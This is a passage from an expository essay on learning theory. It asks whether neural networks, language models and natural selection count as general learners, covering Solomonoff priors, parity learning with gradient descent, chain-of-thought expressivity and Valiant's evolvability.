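Besides Watanabe's conditions, the theorem requires that the parameters lie in a bounded region, that a computer can calculate the model's probabilities, and that every possible example has a probability of at least some fixed positive number.

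The inequality holds in only one direction. Data that a model can fit with a small λ have a fairly short description, but a short description does not guarantee that the model can fit the data. Most statistical models can predict the binary digits of π no better than coin tosses, even though a short program prints them. The theorem shows that Solomonoff's predictor does about as well as any Bayesian neural network that meets the conditions, as one would expect of a mixture that contains them all. It does not imply that a network divides its parameter space as Solomonoff's prior would.

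### A bound that survives a change of source

Watanabe's theorem assumes that new examples come from the same source as old ones. In September 2025 Bushnaq published a bound without that assumption in Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*, a post he wrote at that AI company. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a region of parameter space with volume V. Pick any parameters w* in that region. Let V_ε be the volume of parameters whose log-probabilities are within ε of those of w* for every possible input and label. Then after n examples,

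loss of the learner − loss of w* ≤ nε + log₂(V / V_ε).

The proof uses dominance, as Solomonoff's theorem does. The parameters near w* make up a share V_ε/V of the prior, and each assigns the data at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* assigns. Taking logarithms gives the bound. For example, if ε = 0.001 and the parameters near w* fill 2^(−500) of the space, the learner loses at most 510 points more than w* over 10,000 examples.

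The bound allows the inputs to come from anywhere, so it covers a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and is then given pictures of animals indoors. But it limits only the total loss, so all 510 points could come just after the move indoors. It also assumes that the learner keeps updating, and it helps only if some w* predicts well in both settings. V_ε is generally smaller than the corresponding volume in Watanabe's theory, because it requires agreement on every possible input rather than just on average. Nobody knows how much smaller it is in practice.

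The proof works for any parameterised family of functions, including polynomials, so it leaves open whether networks favour short programs. Goodfire divides that question into two conjectures. The first is that a mixture of programs with limited time and memory can imitate a Bayesian network with a modest increase in description length. Bushnaq thinks this is roughly true. The second is that a Bayesian network can imitate the mixture. He thinks this is false for many architectures, since a polynomial can't run programs.

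Bushnaq tried to prove the second conjecture for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, when they write out intermediate steps. The difficulty came from the many neurons that a short program leaves unused. Very negative biases can keep these neurons silent while their other weights vary freely, but the biases themselves are then constrained. If each unused neuron's bias must lie in the lowest quarter of its range, 1,000 unused neurons shrink the volume by a factor of 2^2,000. The volume argument depends on unused parts not shrinking the volume, which is true of unused bits in a string.

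### Random networks and random programs

Experiments can measure the prior directly in small cases. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) studies functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers gave networks random weights, recorded which function each network computed, and measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

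Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. This bias was strong enough to offset the exponentially greater number of complex functions. Mingard and colleagues predicted quite accurately which functions trained networks would compute, using the bias and how a function's errors on the data depend on its complexity. They also weakened the bias by making the random weights larger, which puts a network in a "chaotic" state where similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Such networks generalised less well when the true function was simple.

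This is good evidence that these networks have a bias towards simplicity, and it shows that the bias depends on the choice of initial weights. It is weaker evidence of a bias towards short programs, because a list of 128 bits is so short that the choice of universal computer could change the ranking of nearly all the functions. The compression method also relies on repeated patterns, so it would rate a list as complex if the list had a short program but no repetition.

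Other researchers have tried to teach networks Solomonoff's prior instead of looking for it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Jordi Grau-Moya and others, 2024) trains networks to predict each next symbol in sequences generated by running random programs with a time limit. To predict well, a network has to account for which programs might have produced the symbols so far, and short programs appear more often in the training data. Ebtekar and colleagues describe two follow-ups from 2026. Aditya Cowsik and others improve both the generator of random programs and the network. Peter Shaw and others train networks to approximate the minimum description length principle, which prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

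These experiments show that networks can learn to behave somewhat like Solomonoff's predictor, but their preference for short programs came partly from the training data. The data can't be the only source. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, No Free Lunch applies to this training too, so a network that does well on new sequences must already have had a suitable bias in its architecture or training method.

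### Small weights and short programs

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that the smallest weights with which a network can compute a function are closely related to the function's description length. The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and gain memory as they run, so they can carry out any computation. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed number δ and no larger than a fixed maximum. If ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to some power p ≥ 1, then for functions f with long descriptions,

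(smallest possible ‖θ‖) / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K is description length again, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

To see why, suppose a network has k non-zero weights. Each adds at least δ^p to the sum, so a small sum means that k is small. Listing these weights describes the network in at most about k log₂ k bits, most of which record the weights' positions, at about log₂ k bits each. Conversely, one can store a program in a network by choosing which entries of a large table of weights are non-zero. The positions carry nearly all the information, and the rest of the network reads the program from the table and runs it.

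Musat's construction approaches the limit slowly. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, but the construction uses nearly 380,000 just to store the program. At a billion bits, it still uses about three times as many as the formula gives.

The theorem also concerns only the network with the smallest weights among those that compute f exactly. Musat shows that minimising the training loss plus a penalty on the weights compresses the data about as well as the best short program. This result assumes that training finds the global minimum and that someone has matched the strength of the penalty to the complexity of the task, neither of which is guaranteed in practice.

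According to Ebtekar and colleagues, an earlier result by Arthur Jacot shows that, under some assumptions, a certain measure of the weights in a network without loops is closely related to the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the same function. They add that nobody yet knows whether practical training makes that measure small.

A theorem about the smallest weights doesn't carry over to random weights, and Musat finds signs that random weights behave differently in looped networks. Suppose we draw every weight independently and let the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the chance of getting a network with small weights falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever output anything. Making each function's probability fall exponentially with its smallest ‖θ‖ doesn't work either, because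 there are too many functions for the total to be finite. Whether large random looped networks favour short programs in some other way is an open question. So the evidence that random weights favour simplicity comes from networks that can't run arbitrary programs, while the partial results for networks that can are negative.

### Are language models Solomonoff predictors?

Wan and Mei (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They argue that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior, and that the trained model approximates Solomonoff induction when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

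For any text x, Wan and Mei describe a program that consists of the model, a compressed copy of x, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for continuing the text. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the compressed copy can be. Adding up 2^(−program length) over all seeds gives M̄(x), which can't exceed Solomonoff's M(x) because M(x) includes these programs and many others. Training shortens the compressed copy, so they conclude that it brings M̄(x) closer to M(x).

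But M̄(x) can rise without ever getting near M(x). The same construction works for a predictor that only counts letters. If a text alternates between a and b for 1,000 letters, that predictor needs about 1,000 bits to encode it no matter how much it trains, though a far shorter program prints the text.

Wan and Mei's formula also implies that M̄(x) falls further below the model's probability for x as the text gets longer. Their code uses about two extra bits per token, so after t tokens M̄(x) is at least 4^t times smaller. Solomonoff's M(x) can be smaller than the model's probability by at most a constant factor, however long the text is. Wan and Mei remove the discrepancy by rescaling the predictions at each step, but this just gives back the model's own predictions.

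The proof also builds the model's weights into the universal computer, so they don't count towards the program's length. For a model with 3 billion parameters of 16 bits each, this leaves out 48 billion bits. A program that is short on this computer is therefore simple relative to everything the model has learned.

Their experiments instead test how the choice of worked examples affects a model's accuracy. They put ten examples in the model's input before it classified messages or news articles. Examples that the model had found hard led to higher accuracy than easy ones in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain was from 76.6% to 90.1%, and the smallest was from 57.6% to 57.7%. However, many theories of learning would predict that hard examples are more informative.

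*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) rejects the claim. Zenil and colleagues argue that the usual training objective rewards a model only for matching the probabilities in its data and doesn't favour shorter programs. Good compression doesn't show that a model has found the underlying program, because a compressor can do well by using statistical regularities alone. They accept that a network may still learn an algorithm, and consider recent systems that combine language models with explicit program-building better candidates. They also report that Wan and Mei's later formulation explicitly assumes that M̄ is already close to M.

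Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits from a fixed collection of about 178,000 programs. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log₂ 10 (3.32) points behind it. After 24 symbols, every model was further behind than that. The best was 4.5 points behind the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 points behind, while others kept losing ground.

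A deficit above 3.32 points is weak evidence by itself, because a Solomonoff mixture on some universal computer could give the counting code a weight far below 0.10. A deficit of 7 to 13 points fits a weight between about 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192. The models that kept falling behind are stronger evidence, because the deficit of a mixture that includes the code can't grow without limit. But 256 symbols is a short run, and models trained on text may be poor at predicting strings of digits. The test counts against the claim that language models in general approximate Solomonoff induction, but it doesn't rule out that they do so on more familiar data.

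### Circuits, kernels and programs

In the discussion with Bushnaq, Hänni suggests comparing networks with logic circuits instead of programs. A short program can run for a very long time, and then only a huge circuit can do the same work. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of work on each input, as a circuit does, so at most one could expect a bias towards small circuits. That would bring the network's prior closer to the time-limited versions of Solomonoff's prior than to the original. But nobody has shown that choosing uniformly among circuits up to a given size favours simple functions as strongly as choosing uniformly among programs does, or that choosing a network's parameters at random amounts to choosing uniformly among circuits.

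Hänni doubts that most combinations of architecture and prior generalise well, and offers infinitely wide networks as a counterexample to the volume argument. With the usual random weights, an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a fixed kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that is set before any data arrive. The network predicts a new label from the labels of similar inputs. For functions of yes-or-no inputs, Hänni calculates that the network adds up parity rules, and that how strongly it favours each rule depends only on how many inputs the rule uses. He compares this to fitting a polynomial.

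In the example with the lamp and 100 switches, such a network would treat all 10^29 parity rules on 50 switches alike, whereas the Solomonoff prior would favour the ones with a pattern, such as "every second switch". Hänni suspects that infinitely wide networks do badly because they don't learn intermediate results, which a circuit needs to build an answer in stages. He did the calculation loosely and warns that it may be wrong. If it is right, any successful version of the volume argument must depend on a property that real networks have and infinitely wide ones lack.

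The evidence suggests that the prior of an ordinary network with suitable random weights favours functions that small networks can compute and that standard methods can compress. Nobody has proved that a practical architecture divides its parameter space among functions as the Solomonoff prior would, or even as a time-limited version of it would. On the mechanism reading, networks therefore have one of the features that the simplicity account requires, but nobody has proved that they count as general. A proof about the prior would also not account for the effects of training. Vaintrob points out that training improves a network through small changes to what it already computes, so it can miss the solution that the prior favours, as it does with parity.

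## What can neural networks learn in reasonable time?

The tractability account classifies a system by whether it can learn with feasible data and computing time. The functions a network's prior favours matter only if they affect this. The classification depends on whether the system is taken to be the set of functions a network can compute, the training that selects one of them, or a trained network that keeps learning from the text it reads.

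### Networks as a class of functions

People sometimes call neural networks general because of the universal approximation theorem. It shows that a network with enough neurons in a single layer between its inputs and its output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, cite a related result that bounds the size of the network needed. If a program computes a yes-or-no function in T steps, some network of size about T² computes it too.

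These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not how to find them or how many examples that would take. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but few people would conclude from this that fitting polynomials is a general way to learn.

Suppose the lamp from the parity example depends on 50 of its 100 switches. A network with 50 hidden neurons can compute this rule exactly. The first neuron fires if at least one relevant switch is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. The output alternately adds and subtracts the neurons' values, so with three relevant switches on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. Anyone who knows which 50 switches matter can write this network down. But there are about 10^29 such networks, one for each choice of switches, and universal approximation doesn't help to pick the right one.

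The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network, so a lack of data is not the obstacle. A procedure that always found the network with the fewest errors on its examples could therefore learn every function that a program can compute in polynomial time. But *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) points out that no such procedure can be efficient if one-way functions exist. Finding the best weights is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden neurons and data that some setting of the weights fits perfectly. A perfect fit also wouldn't be enough, because when a network has many more parameters than examples, most of the settings that fit the examples do badly on new inputs.

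The functions that neural networks can compute form a hypothesis class so wide that no efficient learner can learn it if one-way functions exist. But a class of functions is not a learner, so it can't qualify as generally intelligent under the tractability account.

### Training a specially built network

Gradient descent starts from initial weights and calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction at each step from a small batch of examples or a single one.

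Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD with one example per step can learn whatever any polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random examples. For each kind of problem that such an algorithm can learn, SGD can train a polynomial-size network with particular starting weights to almost the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. The starting weights don't depend on which function of that kind the network has to learn. A single network works for every kind of problem that some algorithm can learn within a fixed polynomial limit on data and time.

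The proof turns the network into a computer that uses some of its weights as memory. SGD leaves some parts of the network unchanged, and these carry out calculations. Other parts make SGD change chosen memory weights in a controlled way. The network can then store examples and run a method such as Gaussian elimination on them. But SGD changes nothing when the network's prediction is already correct, so the network would learn from a biased selection of examples. Abbe and Sandon avoid this by adding random bits to the inputs.

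By an outcome criterion, SGD on this network is about as general as an efficient learner can be. But the starting weights already contain the learning algorithm, and SGD only runs it. An ordinary network starts with random weights, which contain no such algorithm. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) write in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* that networks emulating algorithms are far from practical ones.

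Abbe and Sandon conclude from their theorem only that proving a general limit on deep learning requires some further assumption about the network or its training. They conjecture that a network that starts with random weights can't efficiently learn a function if such networks have almost no correlation with it before training.

### What averaging hides

The theorem fails when each step averages over a large batch. Suppose training uses m fresh examples per step and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. Abbe and Sandon prove that

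accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4).

C is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. J is the total length of the average steps that training would take if the labels were coin tosses. For parity with 100 switches, C is 2^(−100), so the batch size affects the accuracy limit far more than C does. If J/σ is 10 and each batch has a trillion examples, the accuracy is at most 51%. With one example per batch, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the accuracy.

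If the number of switches n is large enough, training on full averages fails to learn parity within 2^(n/10) steps, even if the variance of the noise is only 2^(−n/10). For 1,000 switches, that would be about 10^30 steps and a variance of about 10^(−30). Abbe and Sandon point out that noise this small in the labels wouldn't disrupt Gaussian elimination. As with statistical query learners, averaging removes almost all the information about the rule, and a little noise hides the rest.

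Abbe, Kamath and colleagues show that what stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can learn depends on how the batch size compares with the precision of the arithmetic. Suppose the computer clips each gradient to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. If the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a specially built network can recover single examples and emulate any learning algorithm. If the batch size is much larger than (log n)/ρ², where n is the input length, SGD can do no more than a statistical query learner. When ρ is about 0.001, the first result covers batches of up to about 125 examples, and the second covers batches much larger than about 5 million. The exact power of SGD for batch sizes between these two ranges is unknown.

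A modest increase in precision restores the power of SGD. About 23 bits are enough for a batch of a million examples. But these positive results again depend on a purpose-built network, so they set an upper limit on what ordinary training might achieve.

### Sparse parity on ordinary networks

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested ordinary training on sparse parity, in which only k of the n switches matter, with n up to 30 and k equal to two, three or four. They tried many combinations of architecture, batch size and starting weights. With at least one step size, nearly every combination learned the rule within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. A few, including a small transformer, needed larger batches.

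The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is not far from the minimum for statistical query learners. In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Two results suggest that training was making progress before the drop rather than searching at random. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have under random search, and runs that began with the same weights took similar amounts of time even when they saw different examples. Barak and colleagues explain that the average gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant switches from the start. Training gradually amplifies this difference, although the error rate doesn't reflect it until near the end.

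If k is fixed, n raised to a power proportional to k is polynomial in n, so these results suggest that sparse parity is tractable for ordinary networks. But the training time soon becomes impractical as n and k grow. There are 27,405 ways to choose four switches from 30, and about 10^29 ways to choose 50 from 100. The exponent also increased on larger problems in the experiments. Gaussian elimination takes about a million steps for 100 switches, however many of them matter.

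### Easier examples and intermediate answers

A curriculum presents easy examples before hard ones. Suppose five of the 100 switches matter and, in the easy examples, each switch is on only 1% of the time. When a relevant switch is on, the other four relevant switches are probably off, so the lamp is lit about 96% of the time. When an irrelevant switch is on, the lamp is lit only about 5% of the time. A learner can therefore use these averages to identify the relevant switches one by one, which it could not do if each switch were on half the time.

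Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi trained networks on data that mixed such sparse examples with ordinary ones. When they presented the sparse examples first, 100,000 examples were enough for every parity rule they tried. Without this curriculum, the rule with five switches took about a million examples when sparse ones were rare. They also prove that the curriculum can reduce the number of training steps when fewer than about one example in n⁴ is sparse. A small network trained one layer at a time then needs about n steps with the curriculum. Without it, noisy SGD on a network of similar size needs at least about n² steps for rules with six or more relevant switches.

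A curriculum doesn't always help. It made training slower when half the examples were sparse, and it hardly helped with a target that combined a parity of two switches with a parity of six. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, identify another class of functions, "Hamming mixtures", for which a curriculum with a limited number of stages doesn't help. Easy examples can also be too rare to find by random sampling. If each of 100 switches is on half the time, only about one example in 10^22 has five or fewer switches on.

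Intermediate answers can help much more. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, trained a small transformer to find the parity of 32 unknown bits out of 64. The calculation has 31 small steps. The first 16 each find the parity of one pair of bits, and the rest combine those results in pairs, giving 8 more results, then 4, 2 and 1.

| How Kim and Suzuki trained the network | Result after 350 passes through 100,000 examples |
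|---|---|
| On final answers only | No better than chance |
| On all 31 answers, using its own earlier answers as input | Learned some early steps, but the final answer stayed at chance |
| On all 31 answers, with the correct earlier answers as input | Solved |
| On all 31 answers, using its own earlier answers, with a filter that blocks later steps until earlier ones work | Solved |

In theory, a single gradient step is enough if the network is given the correct earlier answers and somewhat more than n² examples. This works even with averaged gradients. Each small step has only a few thousand possible input pairs, and the right pair predicts the intermediate answer perfectly. The final answer alone provides no such clue to which of the 2 × 10^18 possible sets of 32 bits is correct.

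However, whoever labels the intermediate answers must already know which bits matter. The experiment therefore shows that gradient training can learn a long calculation from a teacher who knows how to break it into steps, but not that it can discover those steps from final answers.

### Solutions that training can't find

Vaintrob and Hänni use parity to object to Bushnaq's claim that deep learning roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. Bushnaq's argument concerned how much of the parameter space each function occupies. Vaintrob replies that training makes small improvements to what the network already does, rather than sampling from that space. A solution therefore needs a "learning story", a series of small steps that leads to it from a typical starting point. The simplest solution may have no such story, in which case training finds a different solution that does.

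Hänni contrasts this with how people invent mathematical concepts. They often work out what a new concept would have to do and then look for one that fits, as in a puzzle whose partial solutions give no sign of being close. He thinks SGD could not find most mathematical concepts directly, but that a system produced by SGD might find them by thinking.

The proofs that parity is unlearnable cover training with noisy or averaged gradients, and Abbe and Sandon's specially built network does learn parity. Vaintrob's claim that the most efficient solution to parity is provably unlearnable is therefore too strong without conditions. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi say that nobody has a technique for proving such limits on plain SGD, although they don't expect plain SGD to do better than the noisy version on ordinary networks.

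Bushnaq replies that a search can be local from one second to the next without being local over longer periods. A learner's current position affects which problem it works on next. Someone who wants to build a car might first design one for an imaginary world where wheels turn without an engine, then use that design as a starting point for a real car. The rules for choosing the next problem can be crude at first, such as repeating whatever worked in a similar case. The learner can improve these rules in the same small steps, until they include methods very different from local search, such as formal logic. Bushnaq still agrees that what networks learn depends heavily on which solutions training can find, and he describes his original argument as a first approximation.

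His reply seems right about what is possible. In an extreme case, Abbe and Sandon's network carries out Gaussian elimination through tiny changes to its weights, but someone had to design that network. An ordinary network can develop a new search method only if each stage improves its predictions enough for training to keep the change. The curriculum and the intermediate answers both supplied such stages, and training failed when it used only final answers.

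Under the tractability account, gradient training on ordinary networks therefore counts as general only in a limited sense. It can learn a problem if it can reach the solution through a series of improvements that show up in averages over the examples, and the practical success of deep learning suggests that many problems are like this. But it fails on large parity problems, which another program can solve quickly from the same examples. Nobody has yet proved exactly which problems ordinary training can learn efficiently.

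### Learning from the context

A trained network can also learn from its prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines in-context learning as adaptation by a network whose weights stay fixed. It treats the prompt as temporary data that changes only the network's internal activations. If a prompt lists 110 settings of the lamp's switches with their results and then gives a new setting, a successful in-context learner predicts the new result without further training.

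A transformer produces each word, or part of a word, in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses an earlier theorem that such a pass can do little more than a TC⁰ circuit, which has fixed depth, polynomial size and gates that compare weighted sums with a threshold. These circuits can count, so they can compute whether the number of switches turned on in a known set is odd or even. But most computer scientists believe they can't decide whether two points in a large network of links are connected.

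This suggests that one pass can't carry out Gaussian elimination on every large set of equations. The question of whether two points are connected can be written as such equations. Each point has a value of 0 or 1, and each link has an equation stating that its two ends have equal values. Two more equations set the first of the two points to 0 and the second to 1. These equations have a solution only if the two points are not connected. A method that could solve every such set could therefore also decide whether points are connected. One pass might still manage small problems, or the random examples that a learner usually sees.

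Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, removes the limit on depth. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text serves as memory and each pass adds another stage of calculation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. Gaussian elimination for 100 switches would then take on the order of a million written steps.

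| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what TC⁰ circuits can |
| About log n | At most what a program can with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | At least every pattern that a finite automaton can recognise |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything computable |

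The middle rows come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises its result for polynomially many steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that in the usual proofs, the network simulates a Turing machine and the words it writes record the contents of the tape. A network can also gain depth by running its layers repeatedly without writing anything. According to results reviewed in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these repetitions can reproduce any deterministic calculation that the same number of written steps can.

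Real models can reread only a limited amount of text, so a long calculation may also need external memory, such as files. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that a model that can run code can write a short program for Gaussian elimination instead of writing out a million steps itself. But running code doesn't remove the limits that apply to every efficient learner. The same post describes a proof about efficient models that, like language models, give every possible text some probability. If such a model predicts the output of a pseudorandom generator at least as well as coin tosses would, its predictions must be almost the same as coin tosses.

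Achille and Soatto extend Levin's guarantee for universal search to random processes, such as a language model writing out its reasoning. If a model writes a correct solution once in a million attempts, and a computer can check each attempt, the search will take about a million attempts on average. Whether it finishes in reasonable time therefore depends on how likely training has made correct solutions, as well as on the architecture.

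Like universal approximation theorems, the theorems about written steps prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* warns that models may not learn to use the steps effectively.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a finite set of Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Some of the trained networks had memorised the training chains, and others had learned a method that generalised beyond them. Each of these two groups divided again, into networks that used only how often each symbol appeared and networks that also used which symbols followed which, making four groups in all. In a sequence that alternates between A and B, each symbol appears half the time, so symbol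 frequencies alone give even odds for the next symbol, while knowing which symbol follows which allows perfect prediction.

Gibson and colleagues traced these behaviours to distinct circuits in the networks. Two networks can therefore both seem to adapt to their context, although one only recognises a familiar chain and the other estimates the rules of a new one. Testing them on chains outside the training set would distinguish the two. Even the network that generalises has learned only a method for Markov chains, which are a narrow class of processes.

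Under the tractability account, a trained transformer limited to one pass per answer is at most a restricted learner. With enough written steps and memory, the same architecture can carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm, so in principle it can be as general as any efficient learner. Whether a particular trained model is that general depends on which methods it learned in training, and finding out would require testing it on unfamiliar families of problems.

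## Is evolution a general learner?

Natural selection is an outer process, like the training that produces a neural network. It makes genomes more or less common depending on how well the organisms that carry them survive and reproduce. Those organisms are separate candidates for generality. A bacterium mostly follows a fixed policy, while a person learns throughout life. Evolutionary algorithms are computer programs that solve problems by mutation and selection, but they needn't respect biology's limits. Valiant notes in *Evolvability* (2009) that such a program may choose its mutations by looking at the current input, act on exponentially small improvements, or always start from a convenient point.

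### What selection can learn in reasonable time

Valiant treats natural selection as a restricted form of learning. An organism faces n conditions, each of which either holds or doesn't, such as whether its cells are making a certain protein. An ideal function f gives the best response, +1 or −1, to each combination x of conditions. The organism's own circuit r also gives a response, and its performance is

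Perf(r) = Σ f(x) · r(x) · D(x), summed over all combinations x,

where D(x) is the probability of x. A circuit that responds correctly 90% of the time has a performance of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

In each generation, the current circuit produces a limited number of mutants, and each is tested on a random sample of conditions. A mutant is beneficial if its average performance on the sample exceeds the current circuit's by at least a tolerance t, and neutral if the difference is smaller than t. One of the beneficial mutants replaces the current circuit, or a neutral one does if none is beneficial. A class of functions is evolvable if, for every function in the class and from any starting circuit, this process reaches performance above 1 − ε with high probability. The numbers of generations, mutants and sampled conditions must grow at most polynomially with n and 1/ε.

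Selection responds only to the average performance of whole circuits, while a statistical query learner can also request statistics about particular features of the examples. Valiant rules out such requests for evolution because the relation between genes and traits may be extremely complicated, and mutation and selection involve no understanding of it.

Monotone conjunctions are rules that respond only when several particular conditions all hold. Valiant proves that this class is evolvable under the uniform distribution, where every combination of conditions is equally likely. Suppose the ideal circuit responds only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold, and the organism starts with a circuit that always responds. Each mutation adds, removes or swaps one condition.

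| Conditions the circuit requires | Share of wrong responses | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7/8 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1/16 | 0.875 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |

Condition 4 is irrelevant, but requiring it helps at first because it makes the circuit respond less often. Once the circuit requires all three relevant conditions, dropping condition 4 helps. Every step improves performance by enough for selection to favor it.

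Valiant's proof needs about n² mutants per generation and a number of generations roughly proportional to n log(n/ε). It allows each mutant about (n/ε)⁶ experiences, which is 10^18 for 100 conditions and an ε of 0.1. A polynomial bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a real population could evolve this way. A later analysis reduced the number of generations to about log(1/ε).

*On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism* (Diochnos, 2021) studies a mutation method taken from evolutionary algorithms. The method can evolve monotone conjunctions, which are rules that require every condition in a set to hold, when each condition holds independently with the same probability and that probability is at most 1/3 or exactly 1/2.

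Parity is not evolvable under the uniform distribution, whatever the genes or mutations, for the same reason that statistical query learners cannot learn it. Every wrong parity circuit has a performance of exactly 0, so selection has no improvements to favor. Valiant accepts that parity looks biologically unnatural and says his theory predicts this.

### Learning from correlations alone

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when some learner can learn it efficiently from correlations alone. Such a learner proposes functions and finds out only roughly how well each one correlates with the ideal function. Evolution can't learn anything beyond the reach of these learners, because performance is itself a correlation with the ideal function. To show that evolution can learn everything they can, Feldman designed genomes that record the answers so far, with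 mutations that are beneficial only if the next correlation is large enough.

If the distribution of inputs is fixed in advance, correlations are as useful as ordinary statistical queries. In the example with the lamp and 100 switches, the share of cases in which switch 1 is on and the lamp is lit is the sum of two parts. The first is half the probability that switch 1 is on, which doesn't depend on the lamp's rule and so can be built into the mutations. The second is half the correlation between the lamp and a function that equals 1 when switch 1 is on and 0 otherwise. Linear rules with 1,000 weights are therefore evolvable when inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction.

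Evolution can do much less if the same mutations have to work for every distribution. Valiant left open whether any significant class is evolvable in this sense, and Feldman later proved that conjunctions are not. But if organisms can give graded responses and large errors are penalized disproportionately, linear rules are evolvable for every distribution, as long as the inputs don't lie too close to the boundary between the two answers.

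Feldman's theorem, like Abbe and Sandon's theorem about gradient training, relies on a purpose-built design. It shows what some possible genome could achieve under selection, but real genomes may achieve much less.

Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, which is called recombination. Without it, beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals compete, and a single lineage has to acquire them one after the other. Varun Kanade proved in 2011 that recombination can greatly reduce the number of generations needed for problems where a learner could ask many of its questions at once, although the population must be larger. Recombination does not make parity feasible to learn, because average fitness is still the only feedback.

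Evolution can still build complicated circuits in stages. Once a few simple functions have evolved, their outputs can serve as inputs to the next layer, and Valiant argues that this can continue without limit if each layer is useful in itself. He calls this evolvable target pursuit. Parity could evolve this way too. There are only 4,950 pairs among 100 switches, so a population can find the parity of one pair by trying them all. If the environment rewarded each intermediate result, 49 such stages would give the parity of 50 switches. The environment would then supply the intermediate answers, as the teacher did in Kim and Suzuki's experiment with transformers.

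Under the tractability account, natural selection is therefore a learner for a fairly wide class of functions. But it fails at some tractable problems, such as parity, which another program could solve from the same experiences if it received them one at a time.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

The mechanism reading of the simplicity account asks which hypotheses a process prefers when several fit. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that selection in their toy population is formally identical to Bayesian updating:

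new share = old share × survival rate / average survival rate

new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood.

The starting population acts as the prior, and each day of selection acts as an observation. A population with equal numbers of creatures for every function has a uniform prior, which is why its survival rate on new inputs never rose above chance.

A small bias in the starting population changes this. Suppose that one creature in 1,000 returns its input unchanged, as survival requires, and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. The tests on 4, 8 and 11 leave only one in 6,859 of the others alive. The creatures that return their input then make up 87% of the survivors, and about 88% of all the survivors live through the fourth day.

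Ebtekar and colleagues assume an infinite population, so every function is present from the start and no mutations are needed. This assumption leaves out the resources that Valiant's theory measures, such as population size. An infinite population could learn parity with 100 switches after about 100 tests, because some creatures would already have the right rule. A finite population without mutations would need about 2^100 creatures to include every possible rule. In a finite population, most new functions have to arise by mutation, so the bias depends on which forms mutations tend to produce.

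### Do genes favour simple forms?

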